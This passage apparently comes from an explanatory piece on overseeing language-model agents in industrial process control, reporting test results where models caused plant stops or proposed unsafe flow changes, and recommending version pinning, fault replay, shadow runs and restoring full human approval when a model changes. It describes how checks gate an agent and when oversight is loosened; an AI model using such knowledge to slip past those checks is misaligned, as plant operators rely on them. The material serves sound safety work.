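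A new model needs the same treatment, even if its maker describes it as an improvement. In OperAItor, with no further check, seven plant stops remained with each of three models and 13 with the fourth. Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini more information about the process in six scenarios that had gone badly, but both models still sometimes proposed increasing the flow out of a drum that was already draining.

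Vyas and colleagues note in their tutorial that a cloud provider may change a model without notice. They recommend fixing the model's version, logging it with every decision, and replaying recorded faults whenever it changes. The replay should test whether the checks accept the new model's actions, since differently worded answers can contain the same command. It should also confirm that the output still has the expected format, which they consider more likely to break than the model's reasoning.

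If every value in a fixed band is acceptable, the agent can return to that band once the new model passes the replay and a short shadow run. Anything the plant loosened because of the agent's good record should go back to full approval, and the count towards 300 should restart at zero, because that record came from the old model.
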